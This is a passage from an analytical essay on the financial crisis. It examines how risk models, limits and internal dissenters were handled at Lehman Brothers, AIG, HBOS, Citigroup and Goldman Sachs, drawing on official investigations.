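The evidence on workload comes from people who worked at the agencies, because the researchers do not try to measure it. In 1999 Michalek's group had seven lawyers and rated 40 to 60 deals a year. In 2006 it had about 12 lawyers and rated more than 600, so deals per lawyer rose from between six and nine to about 50. Witt had no research staff, and he once lost a talented analyst because his boss refused to pay an extra $20,000. At S&P, Raiter's managers cut his requests for staff. Several managers there asked the criteria officer how many ratings one analyst could handle, but they never got an answer.

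Overwork is hard to separate from fees as an explanation, because both agencies were making large profits and could have hired more people. It probably did the most harm to Raiter's model, which needed staff and computing support that he could not get. It is a weaker explanation for the correlation of 0.3, because S&P chose that figure in 2001, before the rush of mortgage CDOs, and the specialists who later calculated 0.8 found the time to do so.

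## Lehman Brothers: models that warned and managers who raised the limits

People at the investment bank Lehman Brothers who wanted less risk lost most of the arguments, even though they could cite the official model. People at the rating agencies who wanted stricter ratings didn't have that support, because they had to argue against the official models.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), by the court's examiner, describes what went wrong in more than 2,200 pages, based on interviews with over 250 people and a review of about 35 million pages of documents. A month later, in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told Congress that Lehman's risk models had "accurately warned" that the bank was exceeding its limits, and that managers had then changed the limits to suit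 their business goals. Lehman is therefore the strongest case against the simple claim that models silenced dissent, although some of the bank's measurements did mislead people.

### How the limit worked

Lehman's main risk measure, called risk appetite, combined possible losses from changes in market prices, borrower defaults and one-off events. The limit was the amount Lehman could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. In a simplified version, a bank that expects to earn $5 billion and wants to keep at least $1.7 billion can lose $3.3 billion. If it cuts its forecast to $4.5 billion, the limit falls to $2.8 billion. Such a limit rises in good years, when managers already want to take more risk, and it depends on a forecast they can revise.

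Every day Lehman compared its measured risk with limits for each business line, each division and the whole firm. A business line could exceed its limit as long as its division stayed within its own. The firm-wide limit was the strictest, and Lehman told its regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it was a "binding constraint on its risk-taking" and "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". But most people at the bank understood that senior managers could grant a temporary exception or raise the limit.

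### Bigger deals and a higher limit

Until 2006, Lehman mostly made loans in order to sell them. That year its chief executive, Richard Fuld, and its president, Joseph Gregory, decided to keep more investments on the bank's own books. They wanted to expand in commercial real estate, private equity and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies with a lot of debt, often to pay for takeovers. These investments are hard to sell in a bad market.

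At the end of 2006, managers raised the firm-wide limit for the coming year from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion, and Valukas says the final figure was apparently a compromise with other senior managers. To justify the new limit, Lehman changed the formula used to calculate it. The previous year's formula would have given a limit several hundred million dollars lower.

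Lehman had a separate limit on any single leveraged loan, which capped both the size of the loan and the amount the bank could lose on it. The limit depended partly on Lehman's equity, which was smaller than its rivals', so the limit kept the bank out of some large takeovers. In late 2006 senior managers stopped enforcing it. Antoncic wanted to keep the limit, and so did Alex Kirk, who ran the leveraged loan business. Fuld, Gregory and the head of investment banking, Hugh McGee, overruled them.

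By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the $250 million limit on losses, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it committed roughly $10 billion more than the limit would have allowed.

Antoncic recalled telling Steven Berkenfeld, who headed the committee that approved these loans, that the total was getting too large. He replied that he liked all the deals. She said he could like one deal or another, but not all of them at once. A committee that judges loans one at a time can approve 30 that each look sensible but all lose money in the same bad market. UBS made a similar mistake when it approved CDO deals individually and set no limit on the total.

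### Archstone

On 29 May 2007 Lehman and the property company Tishman Speyer announced that they would buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman agreed to lend up to $8.5 billion and to invest $250 million for the long term. It also took on about $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that it hoped to resell within months.

Lehman's risk managers said they had very little input into the decision. Nobody seems to have calculated in advance how the deal would affect the bank's measured risk, but it was clearly large enough to break the limit. Valukas told Congress that Lehman would not have made the deal if it had kept to its own limits.

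Lehman usually added a deal to its risk figures as soon as it committed to it, but it left out Archstone until 13 August. The risk managers explained the omission, which looks like concealment, by telling Valukas that their first calculations for the bridge equity had given unreasonable results and that they were trying to find a stable figure. Antoncic said she had not known about the omission and "hit the roof" when she heard. With Archstone included, Lehman would have been over its limit for much of the summer.

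In late August, David Goldfarb, a senior executive, wrote that he thought the limit had already gone up. Antoncic answered that they had not settled the matter, because revenue might slow in the fourth quarter. Under Lehman's formula, lower revenue meant a lower limit, so she was using the model to support her objection. Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion on 7 September anyway, and its measured risk soon passed that too:

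| Date | Measured risk | Firm-wide limit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 (average) | $2.12bn | $2.3bn |
| August 2007 (average) | $3.27bn | $3.3bn |
| September 2007 (average) | $3.7bn | $3.5bn |
| 15 October 2007 | $4.27bn | $3.5bn |

By December the limit was $4.0 billion, the third increase in about a year.

The real estate business was also exceeding its own limit. In June 2007 Jeffrey Goodman, the risk manager responsible for it, warned that it could not keep adding deals without a plan to reduce the risk. He reported that one of its managers felt "trapped", because senior people wanted growth and the business was already over its limits. Management eventually decided not to hold the business to any risk-appetite limit.

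### What reached the board

On 11 September 2007, managers told a board committee that Lehman was within its firm-wide limit, when it was $97 million over. The full board learned of the excess on 15 October from Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer. The board's usual chart showed measured risk next to the limit, but O'Meara had the limit removed before the meeting. He told Valukas that management was not worried about the excess and that he preferred to explain it in person. He gave the directors September's average measured risk, $3.7 billion, but not the figure for the day of the meeting, $4.27 billion.

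A warning about mortgages also became much weaker as it moved up through management. In January 2007 a risk analyst, Dimitrios Kritikos, wrote that Aurora, a Lehman subsidiary, had made its "riskiest loans ever" over the previous four months. Aurora's loans were officially Alt-A, the grade between prime and subprime. In March, managers briefed the board on the subprime market. According to an email from one of the presenters, Gregory wanted them to discuss the risks candidly but without too much detail, and to be optimistic. The presentation grouped loans like Aurora's with prime mortgages and said they were performing as expected. Kritikos later said it was right to leave Aurora's riskier loans out of a presentation about subprime, so this is a doubtful example of suppression.

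### What happened to the people who objected

Antoncic joined Lehman in 1999, a year after it nearly failed, and built much of its risk system. Ten years after the crisis, she told Knowledge at Wharton that she was "just sidelined" by late 2006 and early 2007. She traced the change to a 2006 meeting at which senior people decided to put "the pedal to the metal".

Documents from the time support her later account. Goldfarb used the same phrase in a presentation in March 2006, and Valukas cites emails from that November about her argument over the limit. She wrote in an email in April 2008 that "every one saw the train wreck coming", but this is weaker evidence because the crisis was well under way by then.

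Antoncic also said that managers refused to hedge the bank's hard-to-sell investments because hedging costs money. Valukas found that senior officers also rejected such hedges because they thought the hedges would not work and might even add to the losses.

Her department was in a weak position. Valukas told Congress that it reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although an SEC rule required it to be independent. In 2006 Goldfarb was responsible for both risk and principal investing, which means investing the bank's own money. That September, Goodman mentioned that Goldfarb and others were pushing to take more risk in real estate, perhaps twice as much.

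Lehman replaced Antoncic in 2007, though she was still receiving the firm's daily risk figures in mid-October. Press reports before the bankruptcy said the bank had removed her for opposing its risky investments. If so, it did so almost a year after she had lost the argument over the limit.

Michael Gelband, the head of the fixed-income division, opposed several of the leveraged loans. Fuld dismissed his concerns as an "intramural P+L grab", a fight over which division got credit for profits. Gelband's division carried the loans on its books and received half the income, while investment banking got the other half without bearing the risk. Fuld may have been right about the rivalry, but a division that bears all the risk also has good reason to examine that risk. Lehman replaced Gelband in May 2007, partly because he was not expanding the business fast enough.

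Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, soon decided that the leveraged loan business was far too big. But Nagioff and Kirk believed that Gelband had lost his job partly for saying so, and Nagioff thought he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. On 31 May he showed Fuld a stress test, prepared for the meeting, that showed a possible loss of $3.2 billion. Fuld was surprised and concerned. Four weeks later, Nagioff had permission to reduce the commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion by the end of the year.

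A model therefore helped a dissenter win an argument, although Fuld may also have been more willing to listen to someone he had just promoted. The decision came too late to do much good, because Lehman had many deals in progress and took on another $25.4 billion of commitments before it stopped in August.

### Stress tests that left out the real estate

Until late 2007, Lehman's regular stress tests did not include its commitments to make leveraged loans, which makes Fuld's surprise easier to understand. Valukas thinks Lehman left these out by mistake, but it deliberately left out commercial real estate and private equity. When Lehman introduced the tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets that traded freely, and it held few that did not. It did not change the tests when it started buying far more assets that did not trade freely.

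Risk managers considered adding these investments several times in 2006 and 2007. In February 2007, a draft internal audit report advised Lehman to address the main risks in its portfolio, including hard-to-sell assets and large concentrations in one area. Lehman took no significant steps to do so until 2008.

The tests that Lehman showed the SEC never gave a loss as high as $4 billion. In mid-2008 its risk staff ran trial versions that included the missing investments:

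| Trial | Loss on assets usually tested | Loss on omitted assets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.0bn | $7.4bn | $9.4bn |
| Second | $2.5bn | $10.9bn | $13.4bn |

About four-fifths of the loss in each trial came from investments that the regular tests ignored. Nobody showed these results to Lehman's senior managers, and the bank had bought the assets long before the trials. Valukas called the regular tests meaningless at best and misleading at worst, because they gave false comfort. They also put dissenters at a disadvantage, because in early 2007 someone who feared a collapse in commercial property could show that the bank was near its limits but had no official estimate of how much it might lose.

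The people who were meant to check the tests did not object to the omission of commercial real estate. The SEC knew about this and did not ask Lehman to change the tests. In January 2008 a board committee received papers that mentioned the omission, but none of the directors Valukas asked remembered noticing it. Henry Kaufman, who chaired the committee, said he was not concerned about it.

These gaps weaken the claim that Lehman's models measured risk accurately. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, Vincent DiMassimo, a Lehman risk manager, wrote that risk appetite had not given "clear enough warning signals" and that his department had lacked authority. I think both complaints are fair. The daily figures correctly showed that Lehman was over its limit, but a reading of $4.27 billion against a limit of $3.5 billion could look like a modest excess. The largest loss in the trial stress tests was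 more than three times that reading.

### Why managers went ahead

Lehman's executives took more risk partly because they thought rivals were making large profits from investments that Lehman was missing. They also believed that each dollar earned on a leveraged loan would bring in five dollars of later business from the same clients. When the subprime market weakened, they expected the trouble to stay there, as did many government officials. Lehman had gained ground by expanding during the downturn of 2001 and 2002, and the executives planned to do it again.

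Valukas concluded that these executives trusted their experience and did not feel bound by the risk figures. Like the pilot without an altimeter in Nassim Taleb's analogy, they relied on their own judgment, and they were badly wrong about the market.

Some Lehman managers recognised the mistake within months. In July 2007, when the firm was worried about funding its commitments, the executive Ian Lowitt wrote to O'Meara that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

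Valukas found no "colorable" claims against executives or directors over these decisions, meaning he did not find enough credible evidence for a court to hold them liable. Under Delaware law, a plaintiff would have had to show that the executives were reckless or irrational, and Lehman's limits were internal rules that managers could legally set aside. He did find colorable claims against Fuld and three chief financial officers over accounting that temporarily moved about $50 billion of assets off the balance sheet.

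Antoncic took a similar view of the risk decisions. When Valukas asked why she had not blown the whistle, she said there was "no whistle to blow" because the decisions were very poor but not illegal.

Going to the regulator might not have helped. The SEC learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over its limit, and it asked only whether the right people inside the bank knew. Lehman's directors had supported the growth strategy from the start. Several told Valukas they would have liked to hear more about how large the excesses were and how long they lasted, but none said this would have changed their minds.

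## AIG, HBOS and Citigroup: warnings that were shut out

Lehman Brothers' chief risk officer was able to argue her case, though she lost. Some doubters at the insurer AIG and the banks HBOS and Citigroup had less chance to argue theirs. At AIG, an accountant was worried about certain valuations, and a manager kept him away from them. HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk. At Citigroup, a senior underwriter who reported defective mortgages said he lost nearly all his staff.

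### AIG: a model of defaults

AIG Financial Products, the derivatives unit of American International Group (AIG), insured super senior CDO tranches for banks through credit default swaps. In these swaps, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a security defaults. Gary Gorton, a finance professor, designed the unit's model for analysing these deals. He used a large amount of historical data to estimate how likely the securities were to default. AIG then chose terms under which the model showed no losses with 99.85% confidence, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War.

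But AIG could lose money without any defaults. Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG* describes the risks in the swaps:

| Event | Cost to AIG | Covered by Gorton's model |
|---|---|---|
| The securities default | AIG pays the loss | Yes |
| The securities fall in value | AIG hands over collateral and writes down the swap | No |
| An agency cuts AIG's own credit rating | AIG hands over collateral | No |

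Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion tranche, and its market price falls to 80 cents on the dollar even though every payment has arrived on time. Depending on the contract, the buyer can demand up to $200 million in collateral. AIG gets the money back if the price recovers, but it has to find the cash now. If it has insured $50 billion of such tranches, the demands could reach $10 billion. A firm can therefore run out of cash on its swaps even if none of the tranches it insured would ever default.

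AIG knew that the model left out collateral calls and write-downs. Its executives, not Gorton, decided which swaps to sell and what to charge for them, and the model covered only one of the risks they needed to consider.

Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, still relied on the model's measure, expected losses, when he defended the swaps to the FCIC in June 2010. In testimony quoted by Life Insurance International, he stood by his August 2007 statement that he expected no "realised, economic losses" on them. He distinguished these from unrealised accounting losses and pointed out that AIG had insured only the super senior layer. This defence does not address the collateral. By August 2008, according to the FCIC, AIG had already posted billions of dollars, and the rating agencies were warning of a downgrade that could trigger further collateral calls. AIG was also losing money on a separate securities-lending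 business. The government bailout eventually came to about $180 billion.

### Gene Park's partial success

Gene Park, an executive in the unit, had doubts about the mortgages themselves. In 2005 he looked into the CDOs AIG was insuring and concluded that they had come to depend heavily on subprime loans. He later told the FCIC that he couldn't say whether a train was coming, but "I'm not getting paid enough to stand on these tracks."

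Park and the colleagues who agreed with him won the argument about new business. In February 2006 he sent Cassano a summary of what they planned to tell the banks: the deals now relied almost entirely on subprime and similar mortgages, lending standards seemed to be slipping, and AIG wanted to take a step back. Cassano accepted this, and the unit completed the deals already under way and then stopped insuring CDOs of this kind. Gorton told the FCIC he found it odd that Wall Street kept making them, "given everything we had seen and what we had concluded".

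However, AIG kept the swaps it had already sold and left them almost entirely unhedged. Giving up new sales cost the unit only future fees, but getting rid of the old swaps would have meant paying another firm to take on a risk that the unit's own model put close to zero. The model may therefore have made it harder to act on the second half of Park's concern, although AIG's managers had shown that they could listen to someone who disagreed with it.

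### The accountant who might "pollute the process"

Joseph St. Denis joined AIG Financial Products in June 2006 as vice president for accounting policy. He had worked as an auditor and then as an accountant in the enforcement division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. St. Denis (2008) told Congress in a letter that AIG had created his job partly to fix weaknesses in its financial controls and partly to let the parent company's accountants see what the unit was doing. At first everyone seemed pleased with him. His first bonus was $50,000 more than the guaranteed amount, and in June 2007 Cassano told him to keep working closely with the parent company.

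In August, Cassano shouted at St. Denis for finding accounting errors at a gas storage business the unit was investing in. The parent company's finance staff had put the errors on a list of open questions, and Cassano told St. Denis that he worked for the unit, not for them.

Early in September, St. Denis returned from holiday and learned that a bank had demanded several billion dollars of collateral on the super senior swaps. This alarmed him because people in the unit had always said the swaps could never lose money. He was not an expert in valuing derivatives, but he could see that another firm's model gave a different result from AIG's. He also found a new organisation chart on his desk showing his demotion, which he believed would cut him off from the parent's accountants. He resigned on 9 September but withdrew his resignation the next day after Cassano reassured him.

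In the last week of September, Cassano told St. Denis that he had deliberately kept him out of the valuation of the super seniors because "I was concerned that you would pollute the process." St. Denis took "pollution" to mean openness with the parent company. He resigned for good on 1 October and never received his guaranteed $325,000 bonus.

St. Denis wrote his letter in October 2008, after the bailout, so hindsight could have shaped his account. But he gave up the job and the bonus a year earlier, before AIG's losses were public, and he says he told AIG's chief auditor about Cassano's remark that same month. According to St. Denis, the auditor replied that Cassano had "painted" him "into a corner". By his account, then, the chief auditor knew in October 2007 that the head of the unit had excluded an accountant from its most important valuation.

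That autumn the unit was building a new model to value the swaps. It used the binomial expansion technique, the diversity-score method that Moody's itself had dropped for mortgage CDOs two years earlier. At a meeting with the parent's accountants in late September, one of Cassano's staff handed out slides showing that, under the model, the swaps were still worth more to AIG than they cost. St. Denis attended but had no part in the work behind the slides.

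Among the three firms, a model was central to the dispute only at AIG. The bank demanding collateral had a model that gave a very different answer, so AIG's was not a shared market standard. The firms did share a belief that super senior tranches were safe, based largely on the tranches' ratings. AIG also monitored the swaps with a Value-at-Risk model that tracked the credit ratings of the underlying securities, which made it slow to show trouble already reflected in market prices.

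Even so, no model required Cassano to exclude St. Denis, and pay is a simpler motive. St. Denis had heard from colleagues that the unit's bonus pool received 30% of operating earnings, and that these earnings excluded changes in the market value of derivatives. If so, the bonus formula left out the same losses as Gorton's model, and a $1 billion write-down on the swaps would not have reduced the pool.

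AIG's regulator eventually wrote to the board about a "material weakness" in head office's oversight of the unit. Claims Journal (2008) also reports testimony by Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that AIG's third-quarter 2007 accounts did not disclose that it lacked an adequate model for valuing the swaps. St. Denis had resigned the day after that quarter ended.

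### HBOS: a complaint about selling

HBOS, formed in 2001 when the mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, was a much simpler business. It took deposits, borrowed heavily from other institutions and lent most of the money against property. It had to ask the Bank of England for emergency funds on 1 October 2008, and Lloyds TSB later took it over.

Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS in 2004. His job was to check that the bank complied with the rules of its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints the memorandum about his time at the bank that he sent to a parliamentary committee in February 2009.

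After a detailed review, Moore's department concluded that the bank's sales culture had got out of control. Moore told the board to think carefully about how much sales growth was possible "without putting customers and colleagues at risk". The company secretary left this out of the minutes. When Moore complained, the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis, replied that minutes were not a verbatim record. The audit committee's papers also omitted the full version of a critical report. Moore sent it round himself, and Ellis wrote that "its looks like we're making an issue of it when we're not". But the committee's chairman thanked Moore and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

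The FSA had given HBOS a warning similar to Moore's, saying that controls in its retail division had not kept up with an "increasingly sales driven operation". Moore added evidence from inside the bank and complained that parts of it disliked being challenged. He says Ellis reprimanded him for raising that complaint with the audit committee.

On 8 November 2004 Moore learned he was losing his job in a restructuring. The chief executive, James Crosby, wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone" and that Moore had lost the confidence of key executives and directors. HBOS appointed Jo Dawson group risk director, a new post above Moore's old one. She had been responsible for some of the sales operations Moore oversaw and had never worked in risk management. Moore sued for unfair dismissal as a whistleblower, and HBOS settled in 2005 on terms that stopped him from speaking publicly.

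HBOS has always denied that it punished him. The Herald quotes Crosby telling a parliamentary commission that the bank had not "removed Paul because he was a source of challenge".

### What KPMG investigated

Moore took his case to the FSA in December 2004, and the bank commissioned an outside review. The fullest account of the review is in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official report by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA. FSA staff thought the accounting firm PwC had a conflict of interest because it had recently reviewed HBOS's risk management. They accepted KPMG instead, although KPMG was the bank's auditor and Moore's former employer.

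KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. In April 2005 it reported that Moore's poor relationships with colleagues were a key factor in his departure, and that it had seen no evidence that he lost his job for "performing his job too well". It also found no reason to think Dawson unfit for her job.

The FCA and PRA consider KPMG an inappropriate choice even by the standards of the time, but they think its review was thorough. Moore told the regulators he had not objected to KPMG at the outset. Crosby complained to KPMG that it had interviewed "far too many people for far too long", which suggests the review was not a whitewash.

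KPMG's conclusion rests on weaker evidence than the number of interviews suggests. KPMG told the FSA that the case against Moore was largely incontestable because the non-executive directors criticised him so outspokenly. Yet on 30 November 2004, three weeks after the dismissal, the chairman of the audit committee had written of "very positive feedback for Paul and the team". Directors may have praised his department's work and still found him hard to deal with. But a risk officer who does the job properly will annoy people, and it is hard to tell from interviews with the people who were warned whether they objected to the officer or to the warnings.

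*UK's Financial Services Authority Statement Re: HBOS* (FSA, 2009) says that KPMG's review covered Dawson's fitness for the post but not the general state of HBOS's risk controls. KPMG therefore rejected Moore's explanation for his dismissal without testing whether he had been right about the bank. A later investigation by the accounting regulator, the FRC, did not settle this either. It dealt with the accounts that HBOS published in February 2008, and *Closure of investigation into KPMG's audit of HBOS plc* (FRC, 2017) concluded that it had not been unreasonable at the time for KPMG to accept that the bank could fund itself.

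### Where HBOS lost the money

The losses fit Moore's warning less well than his later fame suggests. The FCA and PRA give these figures for 2008 to 2011:

| Division | Losses on loans and securities | Share of its loans or securities at the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | £6.6bn | 3% |
| Corporate | £21.9bn | 18% |
| International | £15.5bn | 25% |
| Treasury | £6.9bn | 9% |

Most of the incidents Moore documented from 2004 concern the retail division, which lost the smallest share of its lending. He told the FSA at the time that he had good relations with the other divisions. In 2009 he wrote that he had also warned that the bank was growing too fast and threatened financial stability. He may well have said this, but the documents he quotes are mainly about selling to the public and contain no forecast of bad property loans to companies in Britain, Ireland and Australia.

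Angela Smith, the bank's senior officer for financial and operational risk, came closer when she told the FSA in March 2005 that she was satisfied with controls throughout HBOS except in the international businesses. She also said that senior managers put little weight on improving risk management and that the board had deliberately kept it short of resources. FSA staff noted that Smith had been a candidate for the job that went to Dawson, and that this might explain why she "came across so negatively". They raised some of her concerns with HBOS but did not investigate much further. She left the bank that year, and the international division later lost a quarter of its loan book.

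Both Moore and Smith had personal grievances by the time they spoke to the FSA, and other people attributed their warnings to those grievances. A grievance is a reason to check what someone says, but the FSA had a firm with a conflict of interest check Moore's claims and barely checked Smith's.

Later inquiries mostly agreed with the two of them that the risk department was weak. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, called this weakness "a matter of design, not accident" and held Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, responsible. The FCA and PRA found that HBOS had three group risk directors in less than four years. Two had no previous experience in risk, and none stayed longer than 18 months. The bank judged its executives against a list of ten qualities that included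 "heroic optimism" and did not mention risk.

Rank also discouraged argument on the board. Dawson, who later attended its meetings, told the FCA and PRA that Stevenson tended to say he agreed with a proposal before inviting questions. Another executive noticed an "unwillingness to create dissonance". Most directors remembered plenty of challenge, and one called it the best board he had ever sat on. But in 2007, before the losses, the non-executive directors discussed Stevenson's performance and wanted more debate.

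HBOS measured too little of its risk for trust in a model to have silenced anyone. In May 2006 a risk committee asked how much the whole group had lent against property, and several parts of the bank could not answer. In April 2008, 22% of the risk ratings in the corporate division were out of date. Models did more harm at the FSA. The Commission argues that new capital rules, which let banks calculate their own risk weights, took up supervisors' time and distracted them from the quality of the loans. It described the FSA as "a dog barking up the wrong tree". But Smith's warning was partly about models, since she had told the FSA that HBOS had no credible chance of meeting the standard for using its own advanced models.

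### Citigroup: the loan files

Richard Bowen became chief underwriter for part of Citigroup's consumer lending business in early 2006. His staff checked mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders and resold, many of them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Citigroup promised the buyers that the loans met certain standards. If a borrower stopped paying and the loan turned out not to meet them, the buyer could make Citigroup buy it back.

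Bowen testified to the FCIC in April 2010 that by mid-2006 about 60% of the loans in one programme were defective, meaning they broke Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. The programme bought about $50 billion of mortgages a year, so about $30 billion may have had defects. In 2007 the defective share rose above 80%. Many of these borrowers would still repay, since a missing document does not make someone unable to pay, but Citigroup had guaranteed the loans' quality without knowing what it was. Bowen said a risk officer in another programme, which bought pools of subprime loans, changed many of his underwriters' rejections to approvals.

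He reported the defects in emails, weekly reports and committee presentations. Managers expressed concern, he said, but did nothing, because the business was pushing for volume and market share. On 3 November 2007 he bypassed them and sent an email marked urgent to Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, and to the chief financial officer, the senior risk officer and the chief auditor. He warned them of failures in internal controls and large losses that the bank might not have recognised.

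Rubin told the FCIC that he or someone else had passed Bowen's email to the right people and that the bank had acted on it promptly. Citigroup said it had investigated Bowen's claims and changed its system for reviewing loans. Bowen said that after he began to warn managers, he went from supervising 220 people to two, and that the bank cut his bonus and lowered his performance rating. These accounts could both be true, because a company can fix a problem and still punish the person who reported it. The evidence that Bowen gave a warning is stronger than the evidence that his demotion was retaliation, because he wrote the email at the time, while the evidence of retaliation comes mainly from him.

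The email could not have prevented Citigroup's worst losses. The next day the bank announced that its chief executive was leaving and that it expected to write off another $8 billion to $11 billion on subprime investments, mostly super senior CDO tranches, which Bowen's department did not handle. But his 2006 warnings came early enough for the bank to stop buying and guaranteeing more bad loans. Such loans also exposed it to real risk, and in 2013 Citigroup agreed to pay Fannie Mae $968 million to settle claims over mortgages dating from 2000 to 2012.

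Bowen's managers could ignore him without using a shared risk model to show he was wrong. His staff found the defects by comparing loan files with the bank's written rules, and nobody seems to have answered him with a risk figure. Citigroup's super senior desk, in a different part of the bank, did depend on models and ratings, and the FCIC concluded that the bank's senior executives apparently did not accept, or perhaps even understand, the risks of the CDOs they were creating.

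## Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan: where doubts changed positions, and where they later did not

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan both limited their mortgage risk before the crisis because senior people took doubts seriously, and both became examples of good risk management. In 2012, however, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives after its staff dismissed a risk measure that had predicted a loss of almost that size.

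### What supervisors saw at eleven firms

In the autumn of 2007, seven regulators from five countries tried to find out why some firms had lost much less than others. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers eleven of the largest banks and securities firms without naming them. The regulators sent each firm a long questionnaire and met its senior managers that November.

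Some firms saw the growing risk and reduced it, some saw it and accepted it, and others did not fully see it. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at nearly all of them were discussing the changes in the market. At a few, top managers were concerned by the summer of 2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still affordable. The firms therefore often differed more in how soon the concern reached someone who could act on it than in whether anyone was concerned.

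At some firms, layers of management delayed or distorted information. At others, one department knew that lenders had lowered their standards while another kept buying their loans. Some of the more successful firms used default figures from their consumer-lending business to decide how much mortgage risk their CDO business should carry.

The Senior Supervisors Group noticed that risk managers at the firms that fared better had more direct contact with the people running the business. It did not hear complaints that risk departments lacked independence, even at firms with large losses. That does not fit Lehman Brothers, where the risk department reported to the head of a business line, but it does fit UBS, whose controllers were separate from the traders but shared their assumptions.

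The more successful firms also valued complex securities themselves. The few that had their own models for super senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 mostly avoided large unexpected write-downs. Other firms relied on the ratings and kept the tranches on their books at or near face value, even as the underlying loans got worse.

When nobody was trading a security, some firms made a desk sell part of its holding to find out the price. Suppose a bank values $10 billion of super seniors at face value and sells $100 million of them at 90 cents on the dollar. It loses $10 million on the sale, but it now has reason to write down the other $9.9 billion by $990 million. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit would rather not make that sale. Some firms got similar information from disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral, and reported these disputes to senior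 managers.

Firms that did badly tended to depend on one measure of risk, or on several that shared the same weakness. Several of these firms had based both their VaR and their stress tests on the same price history, so the stress tests added no new information. Managers at the firms that did better could quickly change an assumption, such as a correlation, and see how the result moved. They also looked at measures that made no assumptions about probability, including the total face value of a desk's holdings.

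VaR eventually rose, but usually too late for firms to sell. At most firms, VaR based on recent prices was 30% to 80% higher than VaR based on prices from calmer times. Firms reported between two and 16 backtesting exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, whereas an accurate 99% model should produce fewer than one a quarter.

Risk managers at some firms had trouble getting senior managers to accept stress tests based on hypothetical events, because the scenarios seemed extreme. Colleagues gave these risk managers' warnings little weight, but the supervisors do not link this to particular losses.

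### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

At the end of 2006, Goldman Sachs had more mortgage exposure than it wanted, and Daniel Sparks, the head of its mortgage department, was already worried. In early December, after the subprime lender Ownit closed, he told colleagues that more lenders would probably follow. On 13 December he told the Firmwide Risk Committee that two more had failed in the past week. According to the committee's minutes, he also listed the bank's exposure, including $5 billion of loans to subprime borrowers and credit lines to six subprime lenders.

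David Viniar, the chief financial officer, told Nocera that the mortgage business had meanwhile lost money ten days in a row. The amounts were small, but by the tenth day he thought people should talk about it.

Ten losing days in a row are weak evidence of a falling market. If a desk is equally likely to gain or lose on any day, it has about a one-in-nine chance of such a run in a year, so a bank with 20 desks would see about two a year. But a meeting to discuss the losses takes little time, and a standard backtest would have missed the pattern because it counts only days when losses exceed VaR. The mortgage department's daily VaR was about $14 million at the end of 2006, so ten daily losses of $5 million each would have added up to $50 million without any of them exceeding it.

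Viniar called in about 15 people, including the senior traders and several risk managers. For three hours they went through a report listing every position the firm held. They looked at VaR and other models and also discussed how the market felt to the traders.

Viniar gave two slightly different accounts of what they concluded. He told Nocera that the traders felt the market "was going to get worse before it got better". In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, he said that the group reached no definitive view on the market's direction, but that everyone was concerned about falling prices and higher volatility. He had more to gain from looking far-sighted in the earlier interview, but by the time he testified, senators were accusing Goldman of betting against its clients, which gave him a reason to play down any forecast. In both accounts,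 the decision was to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce the firm's exposure to housing. Goldman sold some holdings and hedged others.

For this to work, the daily profit and loss had to be accurate. A trader who overvalues a holding can keep a loss out of the figures for months. Goldman recorded nearly all its holdings at market value every day, and Viniar said this was a key reason it acted early. He oversaw both risk management and financial control, and he brought staff from those independent groups to the meeting. Goldman also used its low valuations in dealings with other firms, and in the summer of 2007 it was the first bank to demand collateral from AIG on super senior swaps that AIG still considered safe.

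At Goldman, the head of the business was worried, the chief financial officer read the profit and loss every day, and falling prices gave them evidence to show the traders. Nobody had to overcome a hostile majority. The case is therefore better evidence that a firm can act on an early, uncertain doubt than that Goldman would have listened to a lone dissenter.

### What Goldman told its clients

Goldman's trading VaR rose from $119 million in the last quarter of 2006 to $154 million in the first quarter of 2007, even though the bank had decided to reduce its mortgage risk. Higher volatility, bets against mortgages or trading in other markets could each have raised the figure. If price changes are assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero, VaR depends on the size of a position and the volatility of its price but not on its direction, so a bank that owns $1 billion of a security has the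 same VaR as one that has bet $1 billion against it.

Goldman did bet against mortgages. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) says that twice in 2007 one Goldman group built up large net short positions, which gain when prices fall, and profited from them. Viniar described these positions as occasional side effects of cutting risk and said the firm then tried to reduce them. He said that residential mortgages brought in less than $500 million in 2007, about 1% of the firm's net revenues, and lost money over 2007 and 2008 together. These figures do not rule out a large bet, since gains on short positions could have offset losses on mortgages that Goldman still owned.

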